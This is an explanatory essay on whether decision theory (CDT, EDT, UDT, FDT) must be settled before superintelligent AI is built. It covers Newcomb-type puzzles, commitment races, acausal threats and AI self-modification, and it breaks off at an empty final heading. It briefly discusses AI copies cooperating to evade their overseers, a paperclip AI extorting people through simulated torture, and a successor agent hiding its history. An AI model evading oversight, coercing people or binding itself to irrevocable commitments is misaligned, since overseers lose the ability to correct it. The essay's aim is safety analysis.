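# Whether decision theory must be solved before building superintelligent AI

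## The rival decision theories and what is still unsolved

Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. For ordinary choices, decision theorists mostly agree that an agent should take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree when someone can predict the agent's choice, or when several copies of the agent are choosing at once, because it is then unclear which probabilities to use. People seldom face such cases in a pure form, but a computer program could face them all the time, since anyone with its code can copy it or run it beforehand to see what it will do.

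For this reason some researchers, mostly at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, held that people must settle the disagreement before anyone builds an AI far smarter than humans. Others expect such an AI to settle it without help, or doubt that the theory has much to do with AI as companies build it. Meeting the first group's demand would take a lot of work, because quite a lot of the theory is still missing.

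### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a good record put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and otherwise left B empty. She has made her prediction and gone. Should the agent take both boxes, or only B?

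Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The agent's choice can't change what is already in box B, so the probability *q* that B is full is the same for both acts. Taking B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever *q* is and however good the predictor is.

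Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected outcome, treating the act itself as evidence. Its advice therefore depends on the predictor's accuracy, *p*. An agent who takes only B should expect *p* × $1,000,000, while an agent who takes both should expect (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first sum is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so above that accuracy an EDT agent takes only B. At 99% accuracy, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

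EDT agents therefore end up rich, and most CDT agents do not. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that this is no reason to change a theory. They can also point to cases where EDT does badly. In one that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

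### Two copies of one program

The prisoner's dilemma between twins raises the same problem without a predictor. The same program runs in two separate rooms with identical inputs, and each copy can cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defected, it would get $1,001,000 and the other would get nothing.

A CDT agent notes that its choice has no effect in the other room, and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other copy does. It defects, the other copy reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as excellent evidence that the other copy is cooperating too, so it cooperates, and each copy gets the million. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the other copy's choice in place of the prediction.

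### Counterfactual mugging and the updateless answer

One case defeats both theories. In Nesov's version (*Counterfactual Mugging*, 2009), Omega, an honest being who can predict the agent, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

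A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the toss, an agent that has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. CDT and EDT agents both refuse, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* records, though before the toss either would have signed a contract forcing it to pay.

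Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed an agent that does not update in this way. Under his updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm and reasons roughly as follows.

1. The agent knows its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output string Y.
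2. It cares about a list of programs, any of which might be the world it lives in. Some of them run S somewhere inside them.
3. For each possible Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X, and asks how the programs would then run. One complete run of a program is an execution history. The agent cannot compute everything, so a module that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to each combination of histories.
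4. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination, adds up, and returns the Y with the largest sum.

Tyrrell McAllister later wrote the rule out formally. With E for a combination of histories, M for the mathematical intuition and U for utility, the quantity to maximise, according to McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, is

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every E.

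The input only identifies which runs of S the agent's answer will determine, and the agent never uses it to rule out worlds. Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If S pays when asked, the balance ends at $0 in the branch where Omega asks and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends at $100 in both. The gap is the same $4,950. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. At these stakes, paying has the higher expected value as long as the decision to pay raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

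Dai soon found a flaw. Suppose two copies of the agent see the numbers 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers. Each copy is choosing the best output for its own input, and neither has any ground for preferring A to B. The repaired version, UDT1.1, ranks whole input-output mappings. For each mapping *f* it computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

picks the mapping *f*\* with the highest value before looking at the input at all, and then returns *f*\*(X). "Say A on 1 and B on 2" is one such mapping, and two copies that break ties the same way will both settle on it.

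### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote their 2017 paper for academic philosophers, who had paid little attention to any of this. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Its question is "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048, will agree although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such outputs "subjunctively depend" on the same function, and they build the theory by putting this kind of dependence where CDT has causation. Simplifying their notation a little, with V for utility and x for what the agent has observed, the three theories maximise:

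- EDT: E(V | x, act = a)
- CDT: E(V | x, do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting one variable directly, recomputing everything downstream of it on a graph, and leaving the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of its own function, given beliefs P and a graph G of what depends on what. In Newcomb's problem, both the act and the prediction are downstream of that function, so the FDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two. It ignores the letter because the termites are not downstream of the function, and it cooperates with its twin. Observations only select which output the agent sets, so it can also pay in counterfactual mugging.

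All this assumes that the graph G is given. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for a graph of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It is hard because the agent has to reason about what would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true. If the function in fact returns "one box", then "the function returns two boxes" is false in the same way as a wrong sum.

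Dai and Soares disagree about how to do that, according to Soares's account, quoted in Bensinger (2021), *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Dai does not endorse cutting and resetting a graph. He prefers something closer to EDT, in which an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, including its own output, would condition on "S returns Y" as it conditions on any other evidence. Soares recalls this as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. The 2017 paper allows for Dai's approach in a footnote, and adds that no one has a formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence, which his approach would need. The graph-based approach still needs a way to get the graph.

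The same exchange shows how much researchers at MIRI disagreed. Abram Demski, one of them, said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject accepted that an agent controls what sufficiently similar agents do, but that updatelessness and counterfactuals were both still debated. An updateless agent chooses from the standpoint of some earlier state of belief, and Demski did not know which one, or whether realistic agents have such a state. He also doubted that EDT and CDT differ as cleanly as the textbook cases suggest. He thought an EDT agent that knows its own coming choice at least as well as the predictor does will learn to take both boxes, because the prediction then adds nothing to what it already knows.

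### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

In Schwarz's first example, someone will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1, and nobody will ever try to blackmail you again. An FDT agent may refuse because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane, since the blackmail has already happened. A commenter correctly replied in 2022 that an FDT agent does pay if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer fallible enough. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail cases, the demand is $1,000, the threatened loss is $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so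 the agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. It would pay if the error rate were above one in a thousand, or above one in a million if the demand were only $1. Schwarz answered, also correctly, that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for the agent to refuse, but his objection then depends on a very strange blackmailer.

Whether FDT agents do better depends on which agents are compared. Agents known to refuse blackmail face less of it over a lifetime, but among agents already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness, however, and a defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the agent cannot control what is in box B. Schwarz adds the case of a man who is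 sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents decline to have children, the man probably does not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so if he follows FDT he has children and is miserable. Commenters objected that the father's choice cannot have been the same, because his existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe it was the same, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Nobody in the thread did this, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a method for drawing the graph.

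Schwarz's criticism is strongest on that gap. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that FDT agents took two boxes would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Some weaker kind of supposition might avoid this, but there is no good model of one. It is also unclear what to hold fixed, such as whether the function would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one. Schwarz told a critic in 2022 that CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations, while FDT is still a sketch.

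Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's payoff cooperates, and one with enough pride refuses blackmailers. He was less comfortable with a case based on a comment about aircraft with three autopilots. Three pilots reason alike from the same data and decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. That would mean something has gone wrong with one of them, in which case it is best to divert. So each CDT pilot seems bound to vote to divert, and the plane lands at the wrong airport even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz called this perplexing and described it as a Newcomb-type problem that is "relatively easy to set up".

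*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. A draft of the paper concedes that the theory faces new conceptual problems. Most academic decision theorists have still not taken it up, and *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* was written to narrow that gap.

### Dai's list

Dai himself came to doubt that UDT was on the right track. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would:

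- People care about themselves in particular. UDT's utility function has no place for such values, and an agent that has them will not endorse them on reflection.
- Commitment races, in which each side gains by binding itself first, can run in the order of computations as well as in clock time, and the obvious way of making an agent updateless about logical facts has no clear working form.
- Reasoning about which of many possible observers one is becomes, under UDT, a matter of preference. Where would those preferences come from?
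- A few CDT agents hidden among many UDT agents do better than the majority.
- Game theory among UDT agents is more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with.
- UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code. Humans cannot, so how should they reason about whose choices go with theirs?
- Nobody has settled whether to use logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, how to define either, or whether the definitions lead to sensible decisions.

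The twins' payoffs can illustrate the problem of the hidden minority. Suppose 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT, and agents are paired at random for a single game without knowing which theory their partner follows. The UDT agents cooperate, since they mostly meet other UDT agents, and average $900,000. The CDT agents defect and average $901,000. Everyone would have got only $1,000 if all had defected, so the UDT agents have no reason to regret their policy. But a CDT agent in that population has no reason to switch to UDT, which is awkward for anyone who regards UDT as simply an improvement on CDT.

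A researcher on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning, replied that no theory could do best in every situation. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A rock can't swerve, so any sensible agent facing one will. Two identical sensible agents can at best share the win, so the rock does better than either of them. Dai answered that his CDT agents, unlike a rock, have a decision theory and seem right to keep it. The researcher also reported progress on several of the seven problems, but withdrew part of the account halfway through the discussion. Dai still regarded most of the list as "wide open", and had by then largely moved on to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how they can be solved.

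Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) studies agents that can modify themselves, using a formalism that does not explicitly represent time or causality; these enter only when a particular decision problem is set up. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that the odd verdicts come from a consideration outside decision theory, something like "cooperating with your past self". That may well make paying Omega easier to accept, but the recommendations stay the same, so a programmer would still have to specify which promises an agent should keep even though it never actually made them.

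### What "solved first" could mean

The claim that people must solve decision theory before building superintelligent AI has at least three readings, with very different requirements.

1. **A finished theory before any superhuman AI.** "Finished" would have to include a definition of logical counterfactuals, a way of choosing the standpoint from which an updateless agent judges its policies, and an account of how such agents deal with one another. Fourteen years after UDT, Dai knew of no definitive solution to any problem on his list.
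2. **A finished theory before an AI acts without limits or correction.** People could build a superhuman AI earlier, provided that they restrict what it does and can still stop or change it. The theory falls due when they give up that control.
3. **No finished theory, but an AI that can be trusted to work one out.** The unsolved problems can then wait. What cannot wait is some assurance that the AI will reason well about questions on which human experts still disagree, and that it will not do something irreversible on the strength of a bad theory in the meantime.

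## Why an unsolved decision theory might be dangerous

An unsolved decision theory is a reason to delay superintelligent AI only if going ahead without a solution is likely to do harm. Researchers have given two accounts of that harm. The first is that an AI with a bad decision theory will make specific and very damaging mistakes when it deals with other agents. The second is that those mistakes hardly matter in themselves, but show that nobody understands reasoning well enough to design a safe AI of any kind. People often treat the two as one argument, although they have different weaknesses.

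### Paying threats

Suppose an AI looks after some resources, and another agent demands 10 units of them and threatens to destroy 100 if the AI refuses. An AI that weighs only the effects of its present act compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100, and gives in. The threatener can predict this before making the threat. If carrying out the threat would use up 5 of the threatener's own units, the threatener gains 10 when the AI gives in and loses 5 when it refuses, so the threat is worth making whenever the chance of the AI giving in is above one in three. An AI that predictably gives in will therefore attract threats and lose 10 units each time, while such a threatener has nothing to gain from an AI that predictably refuses, and may never threaten it.

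An agent that never pays may still be threatened, since some threateners misjudge their victims and some would carry out a threat at a loss. As in the blackmail cases that Schwarz discussed, refusing is better only while such threateners are rare enough. In this example, they must be fewer than one in ten of those who would threaten a victim known to pay. No decision theory can establish by itself how common they are.

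An agent does not always need a new theory to refuse a threat. If paying 10 once would bring ten more demands of the same size, giving in would cost 110 in all, and even a CDT agent would rather refuse and lose 100. The danger is greatest when a reputation for refusing would not help, either because the threat is a one-off or because it is so large that the victim would not survive to benefit from that reputation. A CDT agent that foresaw such a threat could also commit in advance to refusing, since that would deter anyone who examined it later. But the threatener can also commit to carrying out the threat, and then it matters who committed first.

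### Commitment races

Suppose two AIs have to divide 10 units. Each can irrevocably commit to a demand, and if the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. If one commits to demanding 9 and the other finds out, the other does best by taking the remaining 1. Each would like to get 9, so both commit to demanding 9 before checking what the other has done. Both get nothing, when an even split would have given them 5 each.

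Even intelligent agents can end up bound to incompatible demands. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units and will split them evenly if both wait. Let *w* be the probability that the other agent is waiting. An agent that binds itself to demanding 9 expects 9*w* units, because it gets nothing if the other has also bound itself. An agent that waits expects 5*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*). Binding is better whenever *w* is above 0.2, so an agent should wait only if the other is at least 80% likely to have bound itself. If both know this and choose at random with the odds that leave the other indifferent, each binds itself 80% of the time. They then collide 64% of the time, and each gets 1.8 units on average.

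The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described commitment races as a trap for "consequentialists", meaning agents that look only at expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, whichever commitment came first in time, so it can lose by thinking too carefully about its opponent. This pushes agents to commit while they still know very little. Becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, and an agent has to decide how long to think before doing so. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he had had no way to bind himself to it.

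Two AIs can end up in conflict even if both want to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and the Nash follower can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash follower 3.33 and the other AI 6.67. Each AI then sees the other's idea of a fair share as bullying, which it has committed itself to punish.

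Kokotajlo acknowledged that people seldom fight like this. But an AI could commit itself just by changing its code, and some AIs might be hard to retaliate against or have little use for a reputation. He said the stakes were high enough that such disasters needed more thought than anyone had given them, though he did not say they were the default outcome.

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when an opponent seems committed. He argued that a sensible agent would reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, so agents would gain nothing by committing first. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably cope, but he was less sure that people would build one. A developer who asked experts for an account of rationality today would get CDT, EDT or standard game theory. An AI might also learn the same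 ways of reasoning from its surroundings at an early stage, and be caught in a race before it could change itself.

Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and others had got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general theory. Yudkowsky granted that he didn't either, and said he had been describing what a solution would have to look like. His reply gives some reason to think that rational agents can avoid these races, but little assurance that any particular AI would. Kokotajlo came to expect AIs to handle the problem better than humans, who are bad at it and still manage to run societies, but he kept it among his top priorities.

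### Acausal threats

An acausal threat comes from an agent with no causal contact with its victim, and works only because each side can reason about the other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, gives an example. In 2050 a friendly superintelligence simulates other possible histories, and in half of them an AI that cares only about paperclips takes over. This AI guesses that someone may be simulating it, and threatens to simulate them one day and torture them if they have not been making paperclips. Switching off the simulation would not remove the threat, because the same AI presumably exists somewhere else in the universe. The people check its code, find that the threat is sincere, and start making paperclips.

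The threat works only if the victims model the threatener well enough to learn what it wants, and the threatener predicts how they will respond and spends resources on punishing those who refuse. The victims' decision theory matters too. A CDT agent that is sure it is not in a simulation has no reason to comply, because nothing it does can affect the threatener. An EDT agent may well comply, because complying is good evidence that the threatener will predict compliance and leave it alone. A theory that does better in Newcomb's problem could therefore expose an AI to threats that a CDT agent would ignore. All of this is speculation, and Kokotajlo's own worry depended partly on whether such dealings are possible at all.

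The post's remedy is for an agent to commit before it simulates anyone. An agent can put off reading its opponent's commitment for as long as it likes, so it has time to think and choose a modest demand. It also needs a rule for demands that overlap slightly. Suppose both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose only a little. But under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of 90% would leave nothing, so the agents still have to guess each other's demands quite accurately.

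Within a day or so the post's author had put the chance that this works at 75%, and three days later reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any opponent that bound itself without knowing about the exception. If sensible agents all add this exception, blindly binding oneself to an outrageous demand becomes advantageous again, and agents have a reason to race to commit first. Each agent may still add it because it seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged an opponent who didn't know of it.

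The problem was still open in April 2026, when the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, published a plan for work on it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, the two AIs might agree to simulate a war if bargaining fails and to honour the result instead of fighting a real one. They could do this without lowering their demands or agreeing on what is fair.

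DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably do something like this by default, but that earlier AIs or their developers might rule it out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a decoy goal for its enemies to threaten in place of its real one. This is a good reason to keep early AIs from making irrevocable commitments and to be careful about the ones people make for them, but a much weaker reason to finish decision theory before building superintelligence.

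### Failed cooperation

An AI could also lose a great deal without anyone threatening it, as CDT agents do when they defect against their own copies. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous could make this mistake. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which set out MIRI's research agenda and appeared in print in 2017, they wrote that causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system. Such a system could systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were good.

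They also asked whether a copy must have the same code, or whether a program that does the same thing 98% of the time is enough. With the payoffs in the twins' dilemma, an agent that treats its choice as evidence about what such a program will do expects $980,000 from cooperating and $21,000 from defecting, so a near-copy is almost as good as an exact one.

Some programs can cooperate without a finished decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein cite work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some of these reliably cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and opponents cannot exploit them. But *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that reading code can also make an aggressive commitment more credible and so more tempting. It is also not obvious that people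 should want copies of an AI to cooperate if the copies would cooperate to evade their overseers.

In nearly all these cases, the AI does serious damage only if it can give away resources or make binding commitments without anyone being able to stop it. These cases support settling the relevant parts of decision theory before people give up the ability to stop the AI, but they don't show that people must settle decision theory before building a superhuman AI.

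### Confusion about choice as confusion about reasoning

Rob Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* (2018) explains that MIRI worked on decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal holes in the best current understanding of good reasoning. The aim was not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve". Bensinger compared this to probability theory. Someone who didn't know the theory could perhaps use trial and error to build a machine that reasons about probabilities, much as evolution produced humans. But that person would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or safe, or to find the root cause when something went wrong.

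Bensinger quotes Soares, who describes a function *f* that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The whole problem of AI, in his framing, is to find an action that makes *f* large. Doing this with limited computing power requires a theory of uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts. Specifying *f* requires decision theory, to define what "if the AI takes it" means. A deterministic program will in fact take only one action, and CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about what to suppose when considering the others.

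Soares and Fallenstein give the fuller argument in their 2014 agenda. A capable search process finds solutions that its designers never imagined. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Extensive testing is therefore not enough for a superhuman AI, and its designers also need to understand why it should behave well outside the tests. Soares and Fallenstein divide this understanding into knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and knowing why this particular system will solve it. The second has to wait until there are real systems to study, but researchers can start on the first straight away.

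Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which the machine searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large for any computer to build, so real programs take shortcuts. But their programmers know what the shortcuts are meant to approximate, and without that knowledge they would have had trouble justifying confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein believe that designing an aligned superhuman AI also has "theoretical prerequisites" beyond those for designing a misaligned one. They fear that ordinary AI research may never supply these prerequisites, because systems can become very capable without them.

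Less has to come first than the word "prerequisites" suggests. Soares and Fallenstein write that "not all parts of the problem must be solved in advance", since people could hand some of the work to early superhuman systems if they could trust the results. However, they consider the agenda's own topics hard to hand over safely. Elsewhere they say only that the research will make alignment easier.

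The chess analogy supports a limited claim. Chess programmers needed to define the best move, but they didn't need to know it in every position. The counterpart in decision theory would be the missing account of logical counterfactuals, which would define what would happen if an agent acted otherwise. It is much less clear that a designer also needs to know the right choice in counterfactual mugging. Engineers have long used probability while philosophers argued about what it is. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practice often comes before theory, but think it is too dangerous to learn that way with superintelligent AI.

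### Four cases for the research

Researchers have also disagreed about what the theory is supposed to achieve. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected the arguments for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) and found four. HRAD is the part of agent foundations that contains decision theory.

| Case | What HRAD would deliver | Who has argued for it | Implies |
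|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight into safety problems, such as failures that come from flawed decision procedures | Dai | Useful |
| Deconfusion | Less confusion about minds and agents, with or without a precise theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger, Demski | Must come first |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI from the ground up and understand it | Demski, who has said only that it is possible | Must come first |
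| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do, however its makers built it | John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI | Must come first |

The last column follows Rice and Manheim, who say that every case except incidental utility includes the claim that a superhuman AI can't be aligned without HRAD. Precise specification requires a theory that covers some AI systems, while prediction requires one that covers all AI systems, including those that companies train without understanding how they work. Deconfusion requires the least of the three and could succeed without producing a finished theory.

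Not all the people Rice and Manheim quote in favor of deconfusion are so categorical. Demski says that safety work "seems fairly hopeless" while researchers are still so confused. But Soares says only that a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning would make people more likely to be able to build systems that avoid a number of known problems, and Bensinger says that without it developers would be flying blind "to a significantly greater extent". Someone could accept Soares's and Bensinger's claims, which are about the odds, and still want to build first if waiting had serious downsides or other safety methods looked good enough. Dai even worried that decision theory research might do harm by speeding up AI, and gave this as a reason for having stopped working on it.

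Rice and Manheim also state the argument as a logical formula. HRAD is promising if AI safety matters, if safety work based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and if at least one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification and prediction is sound. The claim that HRAD must come first, and is not just useful, depends mostly on the condition about machine learning, which has nothing to do with Newcomb's problem or commitment races. If some other method could make a superhuman AI safe, a finished decision theory might still help, but nobody would need one beforehand.

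## Whether an AI could correct its own decision theory

In early 2026 Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked why anyone had thought that people must get decision theory right before building a superintelligent AI. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had imagined building a "seed AI", a program that would keep rewriting itself until it became superintelligent. Its researchers expected many or all of the program's first components to be flawed and relied on it to find and replace them. A bad decision theory seems to be another such component, because the program could work out how the theory left it open to exploitation, much as the researchers themselves were doing, and adopt a better one.

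Dai replied with a collection of his and Yudkowsky's writings from 2012 to 2019, and added his current view. They give two reasons to doubt that an AI could correct its own decision theory. An AI may not regard its decision theory as faulty, in which case it will keep the fault. And an AI that looks for a better theory may reason badly and end up with a worse one.

### What a CDT agent would build

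Yudkowsky said in 2018 that a CDT agent that improves itself becomes something stranger, which he calls Son-of-CDT, rather than an FDT agent.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon and expects to face Newcomb's problem that evening. If the predictor will examine it at one o'clock, the rewriting affects what she finds. A successor that takes only box B will then probably find the million there, so the agent builds one. But if she examined the agent at eleven and foresaw the rewriting, nothing done at noon can change what is in box B, and a successor that takes both boxes will get $1,000 more either way. The agent therefore builds a successor that takes one box from the later predictor and two from the earlier one, even if both predictors are equally accurate. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, if Omega has already predicted the successor's answer, programming it to pay can't bring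 in the $10,000 and might cost $100, so the CDT agent programs it to refuse.

Yudkowsky thought that other agents could exploit what remains of CDT in the successor. He was replying to the AI researcher Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else but thought an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent had an over 99% chance of being an "existential win". Yudkowsky's example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If an LDT agent predictably refuses anything less than $9.99, a CDT agent will offer $9.99 and keep one cent.

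Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before any such adversary existed. Yudkowsky's answer can be spelled out in steps:

1. The CDT agent considers building a stubborn successor that never offers more than $5.
2. It predicts that a future LDT agent will ignore this and go on refusing anything below $9.99.
3. It treats that refusal as a fact that its choice of design can't alter. Given the refusal, a stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent.
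4. It builds the compliant one.
5. The LDT agent has simulated all this reasoning. It refuses low offers because it knows that its refusals lead the CDT agent to build something compliant.

The CDT agent ignores the connection between its own reasoning and the LDT agent's simulation of that reasoning, because the simulation isn't an effect of its physical choice. A builder that saw the connection would build the stubborn successor, and an LDT agent that foresaw this would gain nothing by refusing $5. Much depends on the second step, though, because an LDT agent that refuses $5 from a truly stubborn successor loses the $5. It has to be ready to take that loss, and the CDT agent has to believe this before the LDT agent exists. If both conditions hold, the LDT agent in effect wins a commitment race even though its opponent moved years earlier.

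Cohen objected that the LDT agent would have to know which agents to treat this way. They can't include every agent created since the first CDT agent, because some human has presumably followed CDT already. Cohen asked whether an LDT AI would be left with one cent if its human creator had a CDT ancestor. And if the LDT agent treats any kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent will build that kind. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that all CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen thought it could be almost anything, since the best design depends on which adversaries the builder expects. Linda Linsefors, another participant, pointed out that the successor could hide its history.

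Hiding could work quite well for a CDT agent's successor. If the LDT agent thinks the other agent will give in with probability *p*, holding out for $9.99 is worth $9.99 × *p*, while settling for an even split is worth $5. In a single encounter, then, holding out is better only if *p* is greater than about one half. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the LDT agent to recognise a CDT agent's successor fairly reliably, and he doesn't explain in his replies to Cohen how it would.

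Cohen also argued that an unbounded first AI would prevent anyone from ever building a rival, so there would be no one to exploit it. In Cohen's view, even a more limited AI would count as a success only if it could prevent challengers, and once people know how to build such an AI, a better decision theory adds nothing. This seems right for rivals on Earth, if one AI gets far enough ahead of the others. It doesn't cover agents that the AI can never reach, such as those behind acausal threats. In another discussion, a critic of CDT argued that most of the value an AI could create might lie in parts of a multiverse it has no causal contact with, and that a CDT agent and all its successors would forgo that value. The defender of CDT replied that nobody can affect those places, since doing so would mean changing mathematics, and that the world within reach should come first.

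In his first reply, Yudkowsky had said that the first AI should do one limited task, enough to stop an unaligned AI built three months later from destroying the world. He conceded that such an AI could plausibly run on CDT as long as it thought only about things near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely modify itself. He still wanted its builders to understand LDT, so they would know which kinds of thinking to restrict. By analogy, he would trust a programmer who understood quicksort and chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose mergesort because quicksort was too hard to understand.

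This fits the interpretation that a finished theory is needed only before people give up control. But Yudkowsky's conditions rule out the self-rewriting program Tyre had asked about.

### Is decision theory more like a belief or a value?

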